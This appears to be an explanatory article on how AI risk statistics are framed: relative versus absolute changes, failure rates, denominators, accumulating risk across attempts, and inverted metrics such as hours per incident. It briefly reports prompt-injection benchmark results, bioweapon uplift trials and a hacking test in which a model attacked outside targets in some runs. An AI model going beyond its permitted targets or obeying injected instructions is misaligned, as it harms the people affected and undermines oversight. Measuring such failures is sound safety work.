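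Only 31% of dentists given counts and 25% of those given relative figures correctly answered how many patients each treatment would save, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dentists given counts did better on the question about antibiotics alone, with 50% correct against 29%.

The two groups made different mistakes. Dentists given relative figures most often answered 25 or 50, as if every patient would otherwise lose several teeth. Many of those given counts answered 97 or 98, crediting the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, though 96 would have kept them anyway. A reader could make the same mistake about an AI safeguard. If 9,998 of 10,000 sessions are safe with a filter and 9,996 are safe without it, the filter has prevented two failures.

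This second mistake may explain why dentists given counts rated the treatment without antibiotics as more effective (6.1 out of 10) than those given relative figures did (4.5), the reverse of the usual pattern. Someone who believes a treatment saves 97 patients in 100 will naturally rate it highly.

Both groups of dentists knew the baseline, and the advantage of absolute figures was much smaller than in the BBC experiment. This suggests that much of the BBC readers' error came from the missing baseline, although the two studies used different people and tasks. The dentists still made errors with the baseline in hand, so a writer should also do the subtraction and give the result, such as "the treatment prevents tooth loss in 1 of every 100 patients".

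### Success rates and failure rates

A success rate and a failure rate add up to 100%, so either can be worked out from the other. If a filter improves from blocking 99% of dangerous requests to blocking 99.9%, both rates change by 0.9 percentage points. In relative terms, the success rate rises by about 0.9% (0.9 divided by 99), while the failure rate falls by 90% (0.9 divided by 1).

| Success rate | Failure rate | Relative rise in successes | Relative fall in failures |
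|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 10% to 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 1% to 0.1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.09% | 90% |

Failures fall tenfold with each row. A reader comparing success rates of 99% and 99.9% may think the two filters are nearly equal, but out of a million dangerous requests, the first lets through 10,000 and the second 1,000. The failure rate is the better figure for judging harm because it is proportional to the number of dangerous requests that get through.

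Failure rates also make some calculations easier to follow. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and its conclusion depended on all of them, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. Thinking in terms of doubt makes this strict requirement easier to understand, because a total doubt of 5%, shared among seven components, leaves about 0.7% for each. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%, assuming the components are independent.

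Experiments show that people judge the same result differently depending on whether it is reported as a success rate or a failure rate. In the Geneva survey, some doctors read that survival had risen from 94% to 96%, while others read that deaths had fallen from 6% to 4%. Of those who saw the survival rates, 52% rated the new drug more effective, compared with 68% of those who saw the death rates. One possible reason is that deaths fell by a third while survival rose by only about 2%.

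When people judge a single option, however, success wording tends to make it look better. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, people rated a drug more highly when they read how many patients it had helped than when they read how many it had not helped. A review, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival rates instead of death rates. The evidence for this effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions. A developer who reports success rates may therefore make a model look safer while making its improvement over the last version look smaller.

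Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, tested whether people choose differently between AI systems when they read error rates instead of accuracy rates. They asked 468 people to choose a system for medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The most accurate system was right 95% of the time but gave no insight into its decisions. A second was right 85% of the time and was more transparent, and the most transparent was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read these accuracy rates, and the other half read the matching error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%.

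People who read accuracy rates considered their chosen system more competent and trusted it more than people who read error rates did, by slightly less than 0.2 points on five-point scales. The wording had no clear effect on which system they chose. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected error rates to push people toward the most accurate system, and the results were in that direction, but the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on choice, and it used error rates far above 1%, so it did not test whether people can tell 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

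Wording may matter more once people are using a system. Hunsicker and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants solved a problem with help from an AI system. They accepted its suggestions more often if they had read that it was 80% accurate than if they had read that it had a 20% error rate. Participants who were given no performance figure accepted suggestions most often, which suggests that even the favorable wording reminded people that the system could be wrong. Extinction risks can also be worded either way, since a 10% chance of catastrophe is a 90% chance of avoiding it.

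### Restoring the baseline in AI results

In OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions reduced attempts on outside targets from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. That is a relative reduction of 97%, or about thirtyfold, and an absolute reduction of 11.6 percentage points, from 12% to 0.4%.

The relative figure depends heavily on the two remaining attempts. With four, the cut would have been fifteenfold, and with one, sixtyfold, while the absolute change would have stayed between 11.2 and 11.8 points. "Thirtyfold" is therefore less reliable than it looks, as is any multiple based on a handful of failures.

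Researchers often use multiples to describe "uplift", or how much an AI model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Anthropic compares Claude with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative for someone seeking help.

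A threefold uplift in a trial of this kind could mean that scores rose from 5% to 15%, which leaves most of the plan missing. A rise from 45% to 90% is only a twofold uplift, but it produces a nearly complete plan. The baseline also limits the possible multiple, since a group that starts at 50% cannot do more than twice as well. Regulators should therefore look at the final score as well as the uplift. The multiple is also likely to be imprecise with groups this small. If the group with AI scores 50%, a baseline of 20% gives an uplift of 2.5 times, while a baseline of 15% gives 3.3 times.

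Relative figures can also make a very small difference look large. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a trial by Active Site in which beginners attempted laboratory work related to building viruses. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the full procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Someone could report that AI reduced success by 21%, though the absolute difference is 1.4 points, or about one person in a trial of 153. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three quarters of the time. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

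The post argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for beginners. Experts presumably start from a higher baseline, so a multiple measured on beginners might not apply to them. An AI that tripled a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 15% could not triple an expert's 50% chance.

### When to use a relative figure

A relative figure is useful when the baseline is unknown or differs between users. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of harmful answers. For ordinary users the rate might fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, and for people who deliberately test the model's limits it might fall from 2% to 1%. "Halved" describes both changes, even though the absolute reductions are 0.01 and 1 percentage points. The developer would need to check that the safeguard does halve the rate in both groups, since determined users may find ways around it.

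Relative figures can also help when a test is made up of unusually hard cases, where the absolute failure rate is much higher than in ordinary use. Comparing two models on the same test may still show which fails more often. But if the test was built from the older model's failures, that model will look especially bad, so the newer model's improvement will probably look larger than it would in ordinary use.

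Farmer and colleagues give seatbelts as another case where relative figures may be appropriate. The absolute risk on any trip is low, but a crash can be severe and the precaution is easy. A similar argument could apply to an inexpensive safeguard against an AI catastrophe. An official deciding between several expensive safeguards would still need to know how much each reduces the absolute risk to see which prevents the most harm for the money.

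In most cases a developer can publish both the relative and the absolute change. Trevena and colleagues describe a format that gives the baseline first and then the increase. In one study, this order lowered people's perception of the risk. A model card could use the same order for an improvement: "The previous model failed in 2 of every 10,000 sessions. The new one fails in 1, which is half as many."

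## Per query, per user, per year: denominators, totals and risks that add up

The same events can look rare or common depending on whether an author reports them per message, user, mile or year. Someone who sends one worrying message in a week of chatting counts as an affected user, even though that message is a small share of those they sent. A total, such as the number of people affected, has no denominator.

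### A small percentage of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company described such conversations as "extremely rare" and did not give a number of people. Two days later, Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reported the same estimate as about 1.2 million people.

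Both descriptions are accurate. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. OpenAI also gave each estimate as a share of messages. Gizmodo put the traffic at about 18 billion messages a week, so those shares can be converted to counts too.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
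| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The shares of messages are smaller than the shares of users because the average user sends about 22 messages a week, most of them about something else. In the first row, the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the share of users does not, so dividing 9 million by 1.2 million does not give the number of such messages per person.

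Platformer wrote that the numbers may look low as percentages but are "disturbingly large in absolute terms". OpenAI agreed, in a BBC story that MyJoyOnline republished, that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people. The best figure depends on the decision. Someone planning crisis services needs the number of people, while an engineer deciding how many conversations a safety filter must handle needs the number of messages. The percentage of users is more useful for comparing ChatGPT with a smaller chatbot.

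The total is less certain than the multiplication makes it look. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those 800,000 people would make up two thirds of the 1.2 million, unless OpenAI had corrected for false alarms. Missed cases would make the total too low. The rows also overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people more than once.

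A total can also rise without any new measurement. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% figure from October 2025 to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people. That is 150,000 more than the earlier total, and the increase came entirely from the larger user count.

These figures describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied, so none of them is a failure rate for the model. OpenAI's automated grading found that 91% of replies met its standards in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, the remaining 9% can't be applied to 1.2 million people to conclude that 108,000 received a bad reply. For real traffic, the company reported only that substandard replies had fallen by an estimated 65%. It gave no rate before or after, so readers can't work out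 how many people received one.

### When readers neglect the denominator

Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, tested how people react to totals and rates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined an urgent business trip to a country of 1 billion people and rated how risky it would be. Some read that 100,000 people there currently had the virus, while others read the infection rate. The table shows the average ratings from two experiments with about 400 people each. Both experiments had a group that read only the total, but the rate was written as "0.0001" in one and "1 in 10,000" in the other.

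| What participants read | Perceived risk, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 27 |
| 0.0001 and the total | 30 to 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 and the total | 45 to 46 |
| 100,000 people in total | 45 to 49 |

The total made the trip seem riskiest, although everyone knew the size of the population. Adding the decimal to the total sharply lowered the ratings, but adding "1 in 10,000" made no clear difference.

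An earlier experiment suggests that many readers of the total ignored the population. Jie told one group about the 100,000 cases without giving the country's population, and gave another group both numbers. The first group's average rating was 3.2 on a five-point scale and the second's was 2.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But with only about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

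Putting the denominator beside the numerator helps people rate equivalent risks alike, at least while the numbers are small. In a third experiment, "1 in 10,000", "10 in 100,000" and equivalent rates with numerators up to 1,000 were all rated between 2.4 and 2.6 out of 5. When the numerator was 10,000 or more, the ratings rose to about 2.9, even for "100,000 out of the 1,000,000,000 people". This may be because people can easily cancel the zeros in "10 in 100,000" but lose track of them in longer numbers. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because the rise only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

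This resembles the ratio bias in the jelly bean experiments, but the pattern is less consistent. A developer who reports "34 flags in 54,218 tasks" at least gives readers both numbers, unlike a headline that reports only "34 flags."

Rates can mislead in the other direction, because readers underestimate how many people a rate represents. Jie asked participants who had read "0.0001" how many people in the country had the virus. About 72% got it wrong, and 88% of those guessed too low. A minister who reads only that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show suicidal intent could also underestimate how many people that is.

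The denominator also affects the estimates people make themselves. In January 2020, before China had regular official case counts, Jie asked 119 people there to estimate how many of the country's 1.4 billion inhabitants would eventually catch the new coronavirus, and how many per 100,000 would. For 53% of them, the rate implied more infections than the total they gave.

These experiments measured how dangerous a trip seemed to the person taking it. A traveler's chance of infection depends on the rate, so reacting strongly to the total is probably a mistake for a traveler, though an official responsible for the whole population has good reason to do so. Jie also used a bare decimal, and people may respond differently to "0.01%". None of these studies tested AI risks, but the results still support publishing the rate and the total together, as in "0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million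 people".

### How small risks accumulate

A risk that is small on each occasion can become large when people face it often. Suppose an attack on an AI system has a 1% chance of success, and the result of one attempt does not affect the next. Each attempt has a 99% chance of failing. The chance that two attempts both fail is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

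For a probability p on each of k attempts, the formula is:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Multiplying the chance of success per attempt by the number of attempts gives nearly the chance of at least one success, as long as the result is small. For larger risks, this shortcut fails. A hundred attempts at 1% each would come to 100%, yet 37% of attackers who make a hundred attempts will not succeed at all. The multiplication gives the average number of successes, which is one because some attackers will succeed twice or more.

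The formula applies to ordinary users too. A person who opens an AI system twice a day has 730 sessions a year. If the system fails in 0.02% of sessions and the failures are independent, that person has about a 14% chance of at least one failure in a year, even though the per-session rate makes the system seem very reliable.

For a catastrophe, each year counts as one attempt. A constant 1% risk each year from 2027 through 2100 adds up to about 52%. A 10% risk by 2100 corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.14% a year, or 1 in 700. An official who finds the 10% alarming but the 0.14% tolerable is reacting to the time window, because both figures describe the same risk.

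In 1978, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein used driving to study this reaction. On a single car trip in the United States, the chance of death was about 1 in 3.5 million and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, those risks grow to about 1% and 33%. People who considered the lifetime risks were more favorable toward seatbelts than those who considered the risks of one trip.

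That comparison changes more than the format, because the lifetime figures also account for how many trips people will take, which few people know. Favoring seatbelts is also easier than wearing one every time. Jie describes a later experiment, by Bonner and Newell in 2008, that changed the time window for whole populations. Various diseases seemed riskier when people read the number of deaths per year instead of per day.

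### When the attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong when the chance of success differs between targets. Suppose an attack always works against 1% of AI systems and never works against the rest. A single attempt on a randomly chosen system succeeds 1% of the time, as before. But 100 attempts on that same system still have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while the formula gives 63%.

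Test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show a milder version of this. The security firm Gray Swan ran a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the rate after one attempt.

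| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. After attacks have succeeded in the easy scenarios, most of the remaining attempts are against scenarios where attacks rarely succeed.

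The result after one attempt would still make a model look much safer than it is, because an attacker can usually try again. It would also be a poor basis for estimating the result after 100 attempts, so developers need to measure how often attacks succeed at several numbers of attempts. When VentureBeat compared safety documents in 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 had results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score. Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

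Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in another Gray Swan test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes similar or better results on every prompt-injection test it includes. Comparing the 2.0% with Opus 4.5's 33.6% wouldn't give a valid measure of improvement, since both the test and the number of attempts changed.

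Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. By the accumulation formula, if the true success rate were 2.3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios. The result rules out a high success rate on this kind of test, but not a rate of 1%. At 1%, an attacker with 100 independent targets would have a 63% chance of succeeding against at least one.

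Real attackers may also learn from failed attempts, which raises their chance of success on later ones. Or a developer may notice the attackers and close their accounts, which ends the series.

Yearly risks have the same problem. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year for ten years, then falls to 0.1% because safeguards improve. The total risk by 2100 is about 15%. If the yearly risk instead rises to 2% after ten years, the total is about 75%. Each total is 1 minus the product of every year's chance of avoiding the catastrophe. A forecaster who calculates the total from today's 1% alone assumes that the yearly risk will stay the same for 74 years.

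The long-run total implied by "1% a year" also depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. If a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the average is 1%, but the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 39%, compared with 52% for a known risk of 1% a year. The total is lower because each safe year is evidence that the risk is zero, so the forecaster should lower the estimate for the next year.

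OpenAI's weekly figures are hard to convert into yearly ones for a similar reason. If the same 1.2 million people showed suicidal intent every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million, or nearly 8% of 800 million users. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, but readers can't tell where from weekly percentages alone.

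### Counting incidents without knowing exposure

OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, but most people who track harm from AI have no comparable figure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases contain only incidents that someone reported publicly or submitted voluntarily.

Such counts rise when systems are used more, when reporting improves, and when systems become more dangerous. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that each explanation has different implications for policy. A regulator might want to restrict a system that has become less reliable, but if better reporting explains the rise, the regulator's own policy may be working.

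Even a precise count of AI use may not provide a usable denominator for risk. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no one knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. In hospitals, the harder problem is choosing what to count. The denominator could be every output from an AI model, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, or every patient encounter in which AI plays some part.

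Imagine a hospital that records 20 harms during a year of AI use.

| Denominator | Number in the year | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Decisions made with AI assistance | 50,000 | 0.04% |
| Outputs from AI models | 2,000,000 | 0.001% |

The rate per output is 200 times lower than the rate per encounter. The hospital could lower it further by running the software more often in the background, without making any patient safer. For a patient, the rate per encounter is more useful, although it counts a trivial use of AI the same as one that determined the treatment. None of the three rates shows that AI caused the harms. To test that, the hospital would need to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI.

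An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. If 2% of a small group suffers harm while almost nobody else does, the overall rate could still look reassuring. Santoro wants healthcare rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

Denominators are usually missing, with self-driving cars the main exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news stories.

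The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the coefficient only to 0.20.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the mandatory reports. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. An official relying on the database would have learned almost nothing about which phase the mandatory reports indicated.

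Differences in coverage may explain part of the mismatch. The database series included crashes outside California and crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision, neither of which the state's reports on autonomous testing would cover. This makes the comparison a harsh test of the database, but a realistic one, since an official using the database to judge the risk in California would face the same problem.

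Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The data fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance.

They propose that experts interpret incident counts using what they know about an industry. For self-driving cars, they read the incident reports and identified major companies entering and leaving the industry. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that changes in incident counts mostly reflect changes in miles driven. That assumption would hide what a regulator most needs to detect, such as a software update that makes every car more dangerous.

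There is no official record of how much people use deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI). Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight software projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. After they adjusted for stars and media attention, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the surge in reported incidents. Changing how quickly older stars counted for less did not alter the main result, but every version used stars as a substitute for use. Someone can star a project without running it, and a single user can make thousands of deepfakes.

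## Hours per incident and other inverted metrics

A rate divides incidents by use, as in 2 failures per 1,000 hours. An inverted metric divides use by incidents, as in one failure per 500 hours. If r is the number of incidents per hour and T is the average number of hours per incident, then:

**T = 1 / r**

A higher T means less risk. Miles per crash and years per flood work the same way, and so does the X in a one-in-X chance, which is the number of sessions or people per case. A developer may prefer "one failure per 2,500 hours" to "0.0004 failures per hour" because the hours are easier to picture. Either format is fine for describing one system, but people make mistakes when they subtract or average inverted metrics.

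The experiments in this section used questions about cars, journeys, internet speeds and floods. None tested hours per AI incident, so applying the results to readers of AI figures is an inference, although the arithmetic is the same.

### Small gains that prevent many incidents

Suppose three AI systems each run for 1,000 hours, and each developer doubles the time between incidents.

| Hours per incident | Incidents per 1,000 hours | Incidents avoided |
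|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 100 to 50 | 50 |
| 100 to 200 | 10 to 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last system gained 1,000 hours per incident and the first gained only 10, yet the first avoided a hundred times as many incidents. If T₁ is the old number of hours per incident, T₂ the new one and H the hours of use, then:

**Incidents avoided = H × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)**

When a system is unreliable, a small gain in hours per incident prevents many incidents. Going from 10 hours per incident to 12 prevents about 17 incidents per 1,000 hours. A system that starts at 100 hours per incident has only 10 incidents in that time, so even eliminating all of them would prevent fewer. A regulator who looks for the largest gain in hours will tend to favor work on systems that are already reliable, even though they have fewer incidents to prevent.

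Inverting a rate doesn't distort multiples. Doubling the hours per incident always halves the rate, so "twice as long between incidents" is accurate for every row of the table. Like other statements of relative change, it leaves out how many incidents there were to begin with.

### Fuel savings and time savings

Miles per gallon is an inverted metric like hours per incident. In 2008, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University asked 77 students to rank five changes of car by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles. Most ranked a change from 34 to 50 miles per gallon first, although it saves 94 gallons and a change from 18 to 28 saves 198. Sixty percent ranked all five changes by the difference in miles per gallon, and only 1% by the fuel saved.

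Larrick and Soll also tested a remedy, which was to show gallons per 100 miles alongside miles per gallon. They described a town with 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon and 100 that got 34, and asked people which group to replace to save the most fuel. Replacing the first group with cars that got 19 would save about 14,000 gallons a year. Replacing the second with cars that got 44 would save about 6,700. Of the 78 people who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose correctly. Of the 93 who also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64% did. The extra figures probably helped because people could subtract them to find the fuel saved.

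A surprising number of transport professionals also made this mistake when they used miles per gallon to make decisions, according to a University of California, Davis, study reported by Streetsblog (2010). US fuel economy labels now also show the fuel a car uses per distance, though less prominently than miles per gallon, according to Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*.

The psychologist Ola Svenson found a similar error in 1970, when he asked people how much time they would save by driving faster. People underestimate the saving when the original speed is low and overestimate it when the speed is high. In *Different heuristics and same bias*, Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2018) gave 123 people in the United States problems of this kind. In one, participants had to say what speed they would need to reach from 50 mph to save as much time as going from 25 to 30 mph over the same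 distance. The average answer was 58 mph, but the correct one is 75. Across all the problems, 47% of answers matched the difference between the speeds, 30% matched their ratio, and 3% were consistent with the correct rule.

The error persists even when people drive the route. In *The time-saving bias*, Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013) had 12 people drive a route in a simulator, then drive it again just fast enough to save three minutes. They saved an average of 6.1 minutes when starting from 30 km/h and 2.2 when starting from 100 km/h, but believed they had saved a little over three minutes each time. The sample was tiny, but the errors were large and went in the directions expected from the questionnaires. The paper also describes a field study in which taxi drivers overestimated their time savings by less than other drivers did, so experience may reduce the bias without removing it.

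*Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision* describes the version closest to a policy decision, in which Svenson asked people which of two production lines to improve, at the same cost, to save the most hours. Each line made 10,000 units. Raising output from 30 to 40 units an hour saves about 83 hours, while raising it from 70 to 110 saves about 52. People again showed the predicted bias toward the faster line. An agency with money to improve one of two AI systems could make the same mistake if it compared them by hours per incident.

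Whether people see figures together or separately also matters. Gamliel and Pe’er (2021), in *When two wrongs make a right*, asked 1,008 people how much more a customer should pay each month for faster internet. One upgrade went from 25 to 50 megabits per second and the other from 25 to 100. The larger upgrade saves 50% more time than the smaller. People who saw both valued the larger at $22 and the smaller at $11, a difference of about 100%. People who saw only one valued the larger at $18 and the smaller at $14, a difference of 24%.

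Gamliel and Pe'er don't think the people who saw one upgrade understood the arithmetic any better. When people judge a single option, they react weakly to how large the improvement is, and this happens to offset their tendency to overvalue large gains in speed. If the result carries over to AI, a table listing several models' hours per incident would exaggerate the differences, while a news story about one model might leave readers nearly indifferent to the size of the improvement.

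The obvious remedy is to report incidents per 1,000 hours instead of hours per incident. In *Pace yourself*, Peer and Gamliel (2013) explored the equivalent conversion for speed, into minutes per fixed distance. Such a conversion may not always change what people do. In a second experiment by Gamliel and Pe'er, people would pay about the same for a fast lane whether they read its speed or the journey time. That task stated the journey's length and usual duration, which may have made the speeds easier to convert.

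### Averages that hide the worse system

Suppose two AI systems get equal use, and one has an incident every 10 hours and the other every 1,000. If each runs for 1,000 hours, they have 100 + 1 = 101 incidents in 2,000 hours, or about one every 20 hours. The simple average of 10 and 1,000 is 505 hours.

The correct calculation is total hours divided by total incidents, which gives the harmonic mean when the systems get equal use. The figure of 505 would be right if each system ran for its own average time between incidents, 1,000 hours for one and 10 for the other, for a total of two incidents in 1,010 hours. But then the reliable system would be getting a hundred times as much use as the unreliable one.

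The simple average also rewards the wrong improvement:

| Change | Simple average | Actual hours per incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 505 | 20 |
| Reliable system goes from 1,000 to 10,000 | 5,005 | 20 |
| Unreliable system goes from 10 to 20 | 510 | 39 |

OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra show how this could happen with published results. The model went after outside targets about once in 8 runs under one set of instructions and once in 250 under clearer ones. Averaging 8 and 250 gives once in 129 runs, but the two sets together had 62 attempts in 999 runs, or once in 16.

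People usually combine miles-per-gallon figures by taking the simple average. In *Consumers’ Overestimation of Average Fuel-Efficiency*, Gamliel and Peer (2015) showed 103 people a fuel label for a car driven half in the city and half on highways. The correct combined figure was 26 miles per gallon, but 71% gave the simple average of 27, and only 14% answered correctly.

The averaging error can reverse a choice, even though one mile per gallon hardly matters by itself. In a second experiment with 484 people, one car got 11 miles per gallon in the city and 24 on highways, while another got 14 and 19. The first car has the higher simple average, 17.5 against 16.5, but over equal city and highway distances it gets 15 miles per gallon and the other gets 16. Across three pairs of this kind, people chose the less efficient car about 70% of the time. Showing fuel consumption reduced the error but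 didn't eliminate it, and Gamliel and Peer (2017) report in *The Average Fuel-Efficiency Fallacy* that it helped only people who understood the new measure.

The error grows when one part is much worse than the rest. Svenson and colleagues asked for the average speed on a 60-mile road where drivers go 55 mph except on a 10-mile stretch with a lower limit. When that limit was 20 mph, the average answer was 43 mph, almost exactly right. When it was 10 mph, the average answer was 41 mph, but the correct answer is 31. The good result at 20 mph was probably luck, since only 11% of answers to these problems fit the correct rule. An AI developer with one very unreliable product should report that product separately, because readers could make the same error when averaging across products.

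### The "100-year flood"

Flood engineers use an inverted metric called the return period. A "100-year flood" is one whose size has a 1% chance of being matched or exceeded in any given year. Polatel (2026), an engineer with the US Army Corps of Engineers, has repeatedly heard people in Florida conclude after a "1-in-500-year" storm that they are safe for another 499 years. Some households drop their flood insurance after a large loss.

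Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested this reaction in *Expressing flood likelihood* (2017). The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes the design. The researchers showed 243 students flood levels for an imaginary creek. One group saw return periods such as "10-year", another saw percentages such as 10%, and a control group saw only the letters A, B and C. The researchers told half of each group that a flood at the 10-year level had happened last year, and the other half that the last one was 10 years ago. All the students then marked how likely another flood was on a line without numbers.

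People who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if none had happened recently, as though one were due. The control group thought the opposite, that a recent flood made another more likely. People who saw percentages mostly avoided both errors, without much loss of concern. A second experiment with 803 people online found the same pattern, with a larger effect for return periods. Percentages were less effective at correcting estimates of the size of the risk, which were still somewhat too high.

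Readers could likewise take "one incident per 2,500 hours" as a schedule. If the rate is constant, an AI system with that record has about a 10% chance of an incident in its first 250 hours and a 63% chance in its first 2,500. After an incident, the chance for the next 250 hours is still about 10%. In practice, it might fall because the developer fixes the cause, or rise because attackers copy what worked, but readers can't tell which from the average alone.

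Polatel recommends telling residents the total chance over a period that matters to them, such as about 1 in 4 over a 30-year mortgage. Similarly, a hospital buying an AI system could ask for the chance of at least one incident during its contract. At one incident per 2,500 hours, that chance is 86% for a contract covering 5,000 hours of use. The percentage is harder to mistake for a guarantee than the hours per incident.

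Return periods can also change abruptly when there is little data. Polatel describes a river gauge with 40 years of records that has just measured a "500-year" flood. After engineers add that flood to the data, they might re-estimate it as a "200-year" or "300-year" flood. The revision sounds much bigger as a drop of 200 to 300 years than as a rise in the yearly chance from 0.2% to between 0.33% and 0.5%.

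### Miles per crash

Among AI systems, inverted metrics are most familiar from self-driving cars. Anyone can use California's mandatory reports to calculate either collisions per million miles or the inverted version, miles per collision. Both depend on which roads the cars drive on, but miles per collision is especially easy to average incorrectly.

Suppose a fleet has a crash every 20,000 miles on city streets and every 500,000 miles on highways. If it drives the same number of miles on each, it has a crash about every 38,500 miles, although averaging the two figures gives 260,000. If the company then moves to 90% highway driving, the fleet goes about 147,000 miles per crash, nearly four times as far, even though no car has become safer on any road. A fair comparison with human drivers has to use similar roads and the same definition of a crash, since counting scraped bumpers makes any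 fleet look worse than counting only crashes with injuries.

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an average group of them would have about a 61% chance of driving 50 million miles without one. The same record from a new fleet is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers.

### The rule of three

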